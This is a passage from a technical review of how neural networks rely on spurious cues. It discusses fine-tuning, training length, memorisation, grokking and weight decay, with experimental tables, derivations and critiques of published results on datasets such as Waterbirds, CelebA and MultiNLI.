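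The last layer accounts for only part of a network's reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on repainted photographs like those that Geirhos and colleagues used for training. When shape and texture conflicted, the refitted network classified by shape 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4% but far below the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues reached by training a whole network.

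### Fine-tuning the whole network

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, usually on a small new dataset. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found that this method often removes the cue no more thoroughly than refitting the last layer, even though fine-tuning can change the representation.

In their main experiment, they added a small box to 60% to 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with its position indicating the class. The other images had no box. They trained a ResNet-18 on this data and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. Then they tested it on images with no box, a matching box or a randomly placed box, and on images where they kept the box but replaced the photograph. For the last test, the table gives the percentage of images that the network assigned to the box's class, which would be about 10% by chance. The results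 are for networks trained with boxes in 80% of the images.

| Method | No box | Matching box | Random box | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

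The fine-tuned networks could recognise the objects, since they were about 70% accurate on images without boxes. But a network fine-tuned with a small learning rate still predicted the class indicated by the box in 91% of the images whose photograph had been replaced.

The two-margin loss shows why clean data of this kind do little to remove the cue. An image without a box has a margin of $\gamma_c$, which doesn't depend on $\gamma_s$, so the loss doesn't directly reduce the cue's contribution. That contribution can change only through weights that the two features share. The original training data didn't penalize reliance on the cue either, because no box ever indicated the wrong class. In balanced data, by contrast, half the examples contradict the cue. This difference probably explains much of why last-layer retraining did so poorly here and so well on Waterbirds.

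Lubana and colleagues connect the failure to the shape of the loss. Two trained networks are linearly connected if the loss has no barrier along the straight line between their weights. They conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after their neurons are reordered, they rely on different features. With small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and continued to use the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped responding to the box. They warn that such large updates can also destroy useful pretrained features.

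Under the conjecture, linearly connected networks need not rely on the same features, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. The tests with altered images are therefore much stronger evidence that the cue survived than the linear connection is.

Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the new and old weights, and the other makes the average representation of each class similar with and without the box. The second term uses the original images with boxes, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100. With cues in 80% of the training images, accuracy was 34.6% without the cue, 69.3% with a matching cue and 23.0% with a random one. These results are far from the complete invariance that the paper reports.

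Examples that contradict the cue work better. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a CIFAR-10 network had learned to associate a small patch with cars, and adding the patch changed its prediction for 33.5% of images of other objects. The researchers then updated the network on images of cars without the patch and correctly labeled images of other objects with it. Afterward, the patch changed about 10% of predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never learned the shortcut.

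*SWiFT* (2025) found that even with balanced data, fine-tuning the whole network gave inconsistent results, while refitting only the last layer generally gave less bias and better predictions. Last-layer refitting did poorly in some cases, which the paper attributes to the network having learned the core features badly or mixed them with the cue.

### When further training favours the cue

Fine-tuning doesn't push a network to drop a cue that still predicts the label in the new data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied an attention head in a chest X-ray model that responded to text in the corners of the images. The head originally responded to the text in 123 images, and it still did in 121 of them after the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, because the text was correlated with disease in the new data too. These counts describe one head's behaviour, so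 they don't show how much the text affected the diagnoses.

Further training can also restore a network's reliance on a spurious cue. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet photographs classified images by shape in 34.7% of cases where shape and texture conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a network trained this way and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs alone did so in only 20.5%, about the same as a network never trained on repainted images. The fine-tuned network still did better than that network on several other tests, including one that depends on recognising shapes. The researchers conclude that it probably kept good shape features while its last layer again gave more weight to texture.

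## Training longer on images and text

The networks in the last section changed mostly because researchers gave them new data. Training longer on the same data can also change how much a network relies on the cue, but the effect depends on how far training has already gone. A network usually fits the majority examples early, since the cue alone is enough to classify them. Later it fits the minority examples too, and training error reaches zero. If training continues after that, only the margins grow.

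After the network has fitted the majority examples, most of the remaining loss comes from the minority examples. The network can reduce this loss by learning the core feature or by memorising the minority examples. Once memorised, those examples no longer reduce the network's reliance on the cue. Training accuracy rises either way, but accuracy on new minority examples rises only if the network has learned something that generalises to them.

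Networks learn the spurious cue very early in training. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, applied a nearest-neighbour classifier to each layer's activations and recorded the layer at which it settled on its final answer. When a cue was easier to learn than the core feature, the classifier settled within a few layers for many images, and this was visible within two epochs in all their experiments. The problem was not visible in accuracy on ordinary validation data.

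### From one epoch to 300

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy after short and long training. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group. The table gives these accuracies on training and test data.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary, training data | Ordinary, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
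| Waterbirds, 1 epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds, 300 epochs | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, 1 epoch | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, 50 epochs | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, 3 epochs | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |

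After one epoch, accuracy is sometimes lower on the training data than on the test data, probably because training accuracy was averaged over the epoch, while the network was still improving.

Longer ordinary training clearly helped on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose by 93 percentage points on the training data and 53 on the test data, so the network learned a good deal about birds that carried over to new images. On CelebA, the rises were 86 and 16 points, so less than a fifth of the improvement carried over. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by 21 points on the training data but did not rise on the test data, so the network seems only to have memorised its remaining exceptions. The worst group may differ between figures, but the gaps between training and test gains differ too much across the datasets for that to matter much.

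Even on Waterbirds, the rise could come from a larger $\gamma_c$ with $\gamma_s$ unchanged. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* comes closer to measuring the two separately. Every few epochs, the researchers gave a ResNet-50 the full image, the bird alone and the background alone, and recorded its average output for each. The output for the background levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird. That fits the two-margin loss, in which the cue's contribution settles early while the core feature's keeps growing. But the averages cover only training images of landbirds on land, so the output for the bird alone may partly reflect memorised details of those particular birds.

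Choosing a better stopping point doesn't fix ordinary training's low worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also searched over penalty strengths and picked the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, at most 7 points better than after full training.

The strong L2 penalty kept the image networks from fitting the minority, and ordinary training did worse with the penalty than without it. The runs with the penalty also used a learning rate 100 times lower on Waterbirds and 10 times lower on CelebA, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

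### Why early stopping helps group DRO

A network that has fitted every training example has almost no loss in any group. It therefore nearly minimizes both the average loss and the worst group's loss, so it matters little which one it was trained to minimize. On CelebA, standard training and group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss, both ended at 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO brought no improvement for networks that fit all their training data, although it was still 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

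If training stops before the network can fit every example, it will still get some wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. Misclassifying all of them adds very little to the average loss that ordinary training minimizes, so after one epoch the network has fitted the majority but not these 56. Group DRO gives most weight to whichever group has the highest loss, so it can't leave them unfitted in this way.

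Early stopping also keeps the gap between training and test accuracy small, because the network has had little time to memorise. A small gap is useful only if training accuracy on the minority is already high. After one epoch of ordinary training on Waterbirds, the gap was 0.4 points, but minority accuracy was about 7% on both sets.

The same reasoning applies to methods that simply give rare groups or classes more weight. Izmailov and colleagues found that these methods' worst-group accuracy fell during training on several datasets, and they also reported results for early-stopped versions. We would expect this decline if weighting affects the path of training but not the max-margin solution.

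Training length has much less effect on what a last layer retrained on balanced data can recover. Izmailov and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining leveled off within about five epochs, even where longer training made the original network worse. In those cases, the later epochs changed how the network used the core feature more than whether the feature was available.

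### Longer fine-tuning of language models

The best evidence in favour of longer training comes from text. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models for up to 20 epochs, rather than the more typical three or four.

One task was MultiNLI again, but with a different cue, which was that the second sentence usually follows from the first when it reuses most of the same words. The HANS test set contains sentences for which this rule fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply that the manager saw the tourists. The other task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The cue was that both questions contain the same words, and the PAWS test set includes pairs for which this cue fails because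 words have been swapped around.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, earlier studies | 84.0% | 53.8% | 90.5% | 33.5% |
| BERT-base, up to 20 epochs | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, up to 20 epochs | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

The comparison with earlier studies isn't controlled, but Tu and colleagues also tracked BERT-base epoch by epoch. Its accuracy on ordinary validation data levelled off around epoch 3, while its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until around epoch 10.

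Tu and colleagues trace the improvement to a small number of counterexamples in the training data. Of MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples, 727 have a second sentence that uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. In QQP, 247 of 364,000 pairs use the same words but differ in meaning. To test whether counterexamples mattered, they removed them from MultiNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. By the time they had removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 examples, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, whereas removing the same number at random did no harm. That is far more than the 727, so examples with high but incomplete overlap seem to have helped too.

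The timing suggests that the models first learned from the counterexamples and then memorised what was left. For this comparison, the minority was every counterexample with at least 80% overlap. BERT's training loss on the minority took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, but its accuracy on new minority examples stopped rising at around epoch 10. Growing margins could explain part of the later fall in loss. Either way, accuracy on new minority examples improved after the model had fitted the majority and before it had fully fitted the minority.

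Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same source of sentences for the same 20 epochs and saw no gain. Their smallest group had 1,521 examples, about twice as many as Tu and colleagues' 727, so scarcity can't explain the difference. But the cues and the difficulty of the tests also differed. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates, and when Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 of them, every model quickly reached 100%. With the same number of PAWS examples, the models struggled to reach 90%. The difficulty of PAWS probably also explains why longer training helped so little on it. More epochs don't add information to the counterexamples, and 247 of them may be too few for learning a hard distinction.

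Common ways of choosing when to stop training can miss the period when longer training helps. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models for six epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's validation loss rose during long fine-tuning while its average accuracy stayed almost the same. If other models behave similarly, selecting by loss will favour an early epoch, before the model has learned much from the counterexamples. Tu and colleagues conclude that ordinary validation data aren't enough for choosing a model, although they used such data to choose the models in the table.

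### Learned or memorised

The simplest check for memorisation is still to compare training and test accuracy on the minority groups. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, the Waterbirds network had fitted the majority groups but not all of the minority examples. Accuracy fell from 47.8% in training to 35.7% at test for landbirds on water, and from 69.6% to 57.0% for waterbirds on land. The gaps in the majority groups were below 1.5 points. The network was therefore memorising some minority examples long before training error reached zero, so stopping when it reached zero wouldn't have prevented this.

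Bayat and colleagues measured memorisation more directly, by estimating how much less confident a network would be in a training image's label if that image had been left out of training. On Waterbirds, the estimates were higher for the minority groups.

*FairDropout* (2025) tracks worst-group accuracy on CelebA by epoch, and test accuracy levelled off at around 45%, well below training accuracy. The researchers then trained a network that had shared neurons and also assigned each training image a few random neurons of its own. Worst-group test accuracy again levelled off at around 45% with these extra neurons active, but was around 80% with them removed. The shared neurons had evidently learned enough about hair colour to classify most blond men correctly. But the extra neurons were trained almost entirely on majority-group images, so they may have carried the gender cue as well as memorised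 details.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it converged, then blurred the training images and recorded which predictions changed.

| Training group | Images | Predictions changed by blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |

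The fragile predictions that Kumar takes as a sign of memorisation could equally come from continued reliance on the background. The blur removed fine detail but kept colour and coarse structure, so it probably obscured the bird more than the background. Suppose $\gamma_c = 4$ and $\gamma_s = 3$, and blurring halves the bird's contribution. The minority margin then drops from 1 to $-1$ and the majority margin from 7 to 5, so blurring changes every minority prediction and no majority prediction, even without memorisation.

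The network's worst-group accuracy on test images was 57.3%, so it had probably also memorised many exceptions. Blurring new minority images that the network classifies correctly would help separate the two explanations, because it can't have memorised those images. The experiment used one dataset and one run, and Kumar gives only preliminary evidence on earlier checkpoints. But the experiment does show that a network can be highly sensitive to the difference between the groups after fitting nearly all its training data.

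### Past zero training error

None of these image and text experiments isolates what happens after training error reaches zero. Tu and colleagues stopped training only a few epochs after the minority loss had become small, and Sagawa and colleagues don't say when their Waterbirds network had fitted every training image. Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, but without a spurious cue. Puli and colleagues trained with a spurious cue for 100,000 epochs, but they used a linear classifier, and its accuracy on their test data was still below chance at the end.

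In grokking, a network's test accuracy rises suddenly long after it has fitted its training data, so late improvement is possible in principle. *Grokking Explained* (2025) attributes this to data in which some subclasses are rare, and includes experiments on synthetic data and MNIST. A network can eventually classify the rare subclasses by using their relations to the other subclasses. Minority groups are also rare subclasses, but these experiments had no cue that worked for most of the data, so they don't show that a network would stop relying on one.

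No study seems to have tracked a large model's reliance on a cue long after training error reached zero. The nearest evidence is from pretraining, where the loss never reaches zero because text isn't fully predictable. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tracks the openly released language model OLMo 2 across its pretraining checkpoints. Accuracy on prompts containing a negation fell sharply at first, then rose again and stabilised. The researchers suspect that early in training the model formed attention components that favour the answer that would be right without the negation. The models they tested still scored only about 50% on negated prompts, even though OLMo 2 was sensitive to negation from early on. Longer training seems to have undone part of the shortcut's effect and then stopped helping.

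The content of the extra training may matter more than its length. In the car-patch experiment in *Stable but Wrong*, a five-epoch update with 50 counterexamples cut the share of predictions changed by the patch from 33.5% to about 10%. A control update of the same length, which used images without the patch instead of the counterexamples, lowered it only to about 25%.

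## Weight decay: when it removes the cue and when it keeps it

Without weight decay, relative reliance on the cue falls because the core feature's contribution keeps growing. Weight decay stops that growth because the weights settle at a finite size, where a larger margin would raise the penalty more than it would lower the loss. Relative reliance then stops falling, unless the decay itself moves the network away from the cue.

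There is a simple argument that weight decay can remove the cue. Suppose a network can fit its training data using either the cue or the core feature, and the cue-based solution needs larger weights. Once the network has fitted the data, the loss gradient is small and weight decay has more influence. It gradually lowers the weight norm, which moves the network towards the core-based solution. But if the cue-based solution has the smaller norm, weight decay should favour the cue for the same reason.

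### Grokking

Grokking, the sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, is the standard example for this argument. Researchers first described it in 2022 in networks learning modular addition, such as $(a + b) \bmod 113$. On the usual account, the network first memorises the training answers, and weight decay then moves it to a general rule that has a smaller weight norm. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) supports a version of this for networks with large initial weights and small weight decay, in which a bias late in training corrects an early bias towards overfitting.

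In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear model with squared loss and an L2 penalty. Their model has more weights than training examples, so many directions in weight space have no effect on its training outputs. Training quickly fits the data by changing the weights in the other directions. The random initial weights remain in the unused directions and add error to the outputs for new examples. Only weight decay changes them, multiplying them by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is therefore proportional to $1/\lambda$.

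For one of their simulations, with 1,000 weights, 100 examples, $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, their formulas imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. The true outputs are so small that a model that always outputs zero would also have a test error below 0.01. The test error eventually falls because weight decay removes the initial weights, not because the model learns anything new.

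A spurious cue differs from these leftover weights because the training data support it. Training on the majority examples keeps increasing the cue weight, which counteracts decay. The cue also reduces the weight norm needed for memorisation. A network that memorises every example needs a norm that grows with the number of examples, so a general rule eventually needs a smaller norm than memorisation does. But at $p = 0.95$, a network that uses the cue has to memorise only 5% of the examples.

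Grokking doesn't require weight decay, and decay can prevent it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model in which the core feature equals the label times a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ other features are pure noise. The weights on the noise features quickly fit the $n$ training labels through chance correlations. The core feature's contribution depends on a product of two trained weights and grows slowly, so test accuracy rises late even without weight decay ($\lambda = 0$).

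With decay, and with more examples than noise features, the core feature's contribution ends at about

$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\,(1 - d/n)},$$

or at zero if this is negative. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is zero at $\lambda = 0.001$. To reach 95% test accuracy, $\lambda$ must be below about 0.00017. A core feature with a small scale needs large weights, so decay removes it first.

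A late rise in test accuracy also doesn't show that the network suddenly switched solutions. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that on modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, the representation improved gradually well before test accuracy rose, while the last layer stayed biased towards the training data. They also traced a reported case of grokking on MNIST to an unusual training setup that made the representation worse early on.

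### Two features with a penalty

A calculation with two linear features shows how decay can favour a cue that the data support. Let the core feature have size 1 and the cue size $B$, with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, so that $\gamma_c = w_c$ and $\gamma_s = B w_s$. Add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_c^2 + w_s^2)$ to the two-margin loss. At the minimum, the penalty on each weight balances the pull from the data:

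$$\lambda \gamma_c = P_{\text{maj}} + P_{\text{min}}, \qquad \frac{\lambda \gamma_s}{B^2} = P_{\text{maj}} - P_{\text{min}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{maj}} = p\,\sigma(-(\gamma_c + \gamma_s))$ is the pull of the majority examples and $P_{\text{min}} = (1-p)\,\sigma(-(\gamma_c - \gamma_s))$ that of the minority. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$\frac{\gamma_s}{\gamma_c} = B^2\,\frac{P_{\text{maj}} - P_{\text{min}}}{P_{\text{maj}} + P_{\text{min}}}.$$

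Under very strong decay, the weights and margins are close to zero, so every example has $\sigma \approx \frac12$. The pulls are then $p/2$ and $(1-p)/2$, and the ratio tends to

$$\frac{\gamma_s}{\gamma_c} \to B^2(2p-1).$$

The factor $B$ appears twice because a larger cue has a larger gradient and also produces more output per unit of weight.

As weight decay goes to 0, the pulls must also go to 0, so $\gamma_c$ grows without limit. At large margins, $P_{\text{maj}}/P_{\text{min}}$ is close to $\frac{p}{1-p}e^{-2\gamma_s}$. The cue weight is positive only if this ratio is above 1, which keeps $\gamma_s$ below $\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Because $\gamma_s$ stays bounded as $\gamma_c$ grows, $\gamma_s/\gamma_c$ tends to 0.

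At $p = 0.9$ and $B = 2$, the strong-decay limit is $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$, so the classifier gets every minority example wrong. The table gives solutions of the model's equations for these values, not measurements on a network.

| $\lambda$ | $\gamma_c$ | $\gamma_s$ | $\gamma_s/\gamma_c$ | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 3.09 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 2.39 | −0.42 |
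| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 1.07 | 0.36 | 1.87 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 6.78 | 1.06 | 0.16 | 5.72 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 15.19 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 14.11 |

The minority margin turns negative when $\lambda$ rises above about 0.12. Absolute reliance hardly changes between $\lambda = 10^{-8}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, while relative reliance rises thirteenfold. Only very strong decay reduces the cue's contribution, and it reduces the core feature's contribution even more.

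Puli and colleagues found a similar effect with $B = 10$, for which the strong-decay limit is 80. In the noisy linear task described earlier, this time with 800 input dimensions, a penalty of $10^{-8}$ raised test accuracy slightly, to about 50%. Smaller penalties made little difference, and larger ones made accuracy worse than no penalty. They explain that, for a given norm, the classifier reaches a lower loss with the cue and noise than with the core feature. The small gain at $10^{-8}$ probably came from less memorisation, since the penalty also lowered the test loss on minority examples.

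### Ridge regression with a correlated cue

Squared loss removes the cue from the two-feature model when there is no penalty, so adding one can only bring the cue back. With $B = 1$ and a penalty of $\lambda(w_c^2 + w_s^2)$ on top of the average squared error, the solution has

$$\frac{\gamma_s}{\gamma_c} = \frac{(2p-1)\,\lambda}{4p(1-p) + \lambda}.$$

At $p = 0.9$, relative reliance on the cue rises from 0 towards 0.8 as $\lambda$ grows. The cue's absolute contribution rises to 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.6$ and then falls, because the penalty shrinks the whole output. Measuring absolute reliance would therefore make very strong decay look helpful, even though relative reliance keeps rising.

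*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proved a general version for features with many dimensions. They replaced the core feature with one from an unrelated example and measured the covariance between the output and the original label. With no penalty and enough examples, this covariance was zero on average. As the penalty $\lambda$ increased, the covariance rose at first and vanished only when the penalty was large enough to shrink the output towards zero.

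They also proved that, under some conditions on the data, the $\lambda$ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance on the cue is still rising. Under these conditions, tuning weight decay on validation data with the same spurious correlation as the training data will select a value that makes the model use the cue. This choice is sensible for such data because the cue helps the model estimate the core feature's effect when labels are noisy and data is limited.

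Setting the weight decay strength $\lambda$ to zero may not remove the penalty's effect in a large model. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a network with a very wide, fixed random first layer and a trained second layer behaves like a linear model with an extra penalty, even at $\lambda = 0$. In their example, this extra penalty was about 0.05 with tanh activation and 0.005 with a nearly linear activation. Without explicit weight decay, only the tanh network relied noticeably on the cue. Two-layer networks with both layers trained also kept using the cue when $\lambda$ was close to zero, on two-class Coloured MNIST and on CIFAR-10 boats and trucks.

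### The norm-hierarchy theory

Truong and Truong make the most ambitious case that weight decay removes shortcuts. They call their theory the norm-hierarchy transition and apply it to both grokking and spurious cues. It assumes that cue-based solutions have a squared norm of at least $V_{\text{cue}}$, that some core-based solution has a smaller one, $V_{\text{core}}$, and that training reaches a cue-based solution first. The time until the network switches is then

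$$T = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{cue}}}{V_{\text{core}}}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors".

The derivation assumes that the loss gradient is zero once the network has fitted the data. Each step then multiplies the weights by a constant slightly below 1, so the norm falls exponentially. Truong and Truong trained on CIFAR-10 with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. At their initial learning rate of 0.001, a tenfold fall in the squared norm would take about 59 epochs with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 590 with $\lambda = 0.01$, which is longer than their 200-epoch runs.

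The theory therefore predicts that the network keeps relying on the cue under weak decay, switches to the core feature after a delay under intermediate decay, and cannot fit the data at all under strong decay.

The proof has a serious gap, because it counts the network as having switched to the core feature once its norm has fallen to $V_{\text{core}}$. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same constant multiplies $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ by the same factor, so uniform shrinkage doesn't change how much the network relies on the cue relative to the core feature. Only the loss gradient could make the network replace the cue with the core feature, and the proof sets that gradient to zero.

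The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has the larger norm. Its main definition gives the cue-based solution the larger norm, as the delay law requires. But when it explains why training reaches this solution first, and again when it discusses large language models, it says the cue-based solution has the smaller norm. If so, the logarithm is negative and weight decay should favour the cue.

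According to the paper, its experiments confirm the first ordering, with norm ratios of up to 37 on CIFAR-10. But the ratio of 37 in its results comes from CelebA and compares networks trained at $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$. This ratio shows that stronger decay gives smaller weights, but it doesn't compare the norms of cue-based and core-based solutions.

### Testing the theory on its own data

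The main experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders at $p = 0.95$. The table gives accuracy on photographs without borders for CIFAR-10 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. The small CNN has six convolutional layers. Batch normalisation rescales each channel's activations using their average and spread over a batch.

| Data and network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
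|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| CelebA, small CNN | 89.1% | 88.0% | 87.0% |

For the small CNN on CIFAR-10, weak decay means $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01, intermediate decay 0.05 to 0.3, and strong decay 0.5 to 1. The ResNets used 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the CelebA networks used 0.001, 0.1 and 1.

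The paper's main model, a small CNN, did best under weak decay, although one caption puts the peak in the intermediate range. The ResNet-18 results do fit the theory, since accuracy peaked at intermediate decay both with and without batch normalisation. But each ResNet setting had only one run, and four runs of the small CNN at a single setting had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. The 10-point gain without normalisation is therefore more convincing than the 4-point gain with it.

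Accuracy on images without borders measures how well the network recognises objects, but not whether it has dropped the cue. Truong and Truong also tested the small CNN on plain grey images with coloured borders. They report a shortcut reliance of 0.7 at $\lambda = 0.1$, in the intermediate range. This is apparently the share of grey images that the network assigned to the border's class, which would be 0.1 by chance. Even a weak cue could decide the answer when the image contains no object, but the border clearly still had some influence.

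The fall in norm was also a poor guide to what the network had learned. In a ResNet-18 with group normalisation, which rescales channels within each image, the squared norm fell 67% from its peak and accuracy was 50.5%. With batch normalisation, the squared norm fell 66% and accuracy was 78.1%. Truong and Truong conclude that a falling norm is necessary for the switch but not sufficient.

It is doubtful that weight decay is even necessary in networks with batch normalisation. Scaling the weights just before a batch normalisation layer by a constant barely changes the layer's output, so networks that compute the same function can have very different norms. Shrinking these weights makes each gradient step larger relative to them, so the benefit of intermediate decay could come from a higher effective learning rate.

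On CIFAR-10, the delay did not grow in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and the correlation between the two was $-0.43$. The theory predicts proportional growth, which does occur in ridge regression. Truong and Truong attribute the CIFAR-10 result to a lack of "clean norm separation", meaning that the norm doesn't track the change from cue to core feature closely enough. They score this separation at about 1 for modular arithmetic, 0.5 to 0.7 for CIFAR-10, and about zero or slightly below for Waterbirds and CelebA. Poor separation could explain the failures, but they leave predicting the norm ratios in advance to future work.

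On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 7.2% and 9.3% at every weight decay strength from 0.0001 to 1. The small CNN started from random weights, and other networks trained that way on this dataset also failed to learn to recognize the birds. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether decay removes a cue after a network has learned the core feature.

The CelebA task was also unusual, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the cue. Worst-group accuracy was within about 3 points of average accuracy, so the networks can't have relied on hair colour much. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly as weight decay increased. The paper counts this trend as a successful prediction, although the three regimes imply that intermediate decay should do best.

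Truong and Truong also argue that the last layer drops the cue before earlier layers do. On CIFAR-10, the last layer's squared norm fell by 45% from its peak and the first layer's by 31%. On CelebA, though, stronger decay raised the ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's from 0.65 to 2.33. Truong and Truong treat both results as support, but neither shows what the layers responded to. Showing that would require testing the layers with the cue and core feature separated.

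### Weight decay in larger networks

Some weight decay can help pretrained networks. When Izmailov and colleagues varied its strength for a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was lowest without decay, about 5 points below the best setting. But after they retrained the last layer on balanced data, the network trained without decay did best. They conclude that strong decay on Waterbirds and CelebA reduced the last layer's reliance on the cue without improving the representation. Decay seemed to help the network learn better core features only on a set of satellite images.

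These gains are consistent with the two-feature calculation, because that model can't memorise examples. In a large network, decay also limits memorisation, so the minority examples keep producing gradients that oppose the cue for longer. If this effect outweighs the loss of core margin, moderate decay reduces relative reliance on the cue. Stronger decay could reverse the gain, as it did in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

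The benefit is not consistent, however. Sagawa and colleagues, studying model size, found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group accuracy on all three datasets at every penalty strength, and that strong penalties left this accuracy similar or worse. Qiu and colleagues' Boolean networks also kept the cue at several strengths of weight decay. By contrast, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that on one image dataset, weight decay mattered more for robustness to the cue than the number of training images with masks marking what to ignore.

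Strong penalties did help large networks when Sagawa and colleagues gave every group equal weight in the loss, and the two-feature calculation suggests why. Equal weighting has the same effect on the loss as setting $p = 0.5$, so the strong-decay limit, $B^2(2p-1)$, becomes zero. Without decay, the weighting eventually stops affecting the direction of the weights. Strong decay preserves the weighting's effect by keeping the margins small, but if the loss isn't weighted, strong decay preserves the majority's influence in the same way.

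### Which solution has the smaller norm

Whether decay removes the cue depends on which solution reaches a given margin with the smaller norm. Under strong decay, the relevant margin is the average over examples, because the penalty prevents the network from fitting every example. In the two-feature model, a unit of core weight adds 1 to the average margin and a unit of cue weight adds $B(2p-1)$, or 1.6 at $p = 0.9$ and $B = 2$. The cue therefore needs less weight than the core feature to reach the same average margin.

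Under very weak decay, the network can fit every example, so the smallest margin is what matters. Putting any weight on the cue lowers the margin on minority examples, so using only the core feature requires the smallest weights when every example has the same core signal. With geometric skew or memorisation, using the cue can still require smaller weights. In the earlier example with well-hidden birds, weak decay would lead to the classifier that also uses the cue.

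The network's structure matters as well. Suppose that separate neurons carry the cue and the core feature, and that each contribution is a product of one weight in each of two layers. Gning and Dohmatob use the fact that an L2 penalty on two such weights acts like an L1 penalty on their product. Applied to both features, the cheapest way to produce given contributions costs

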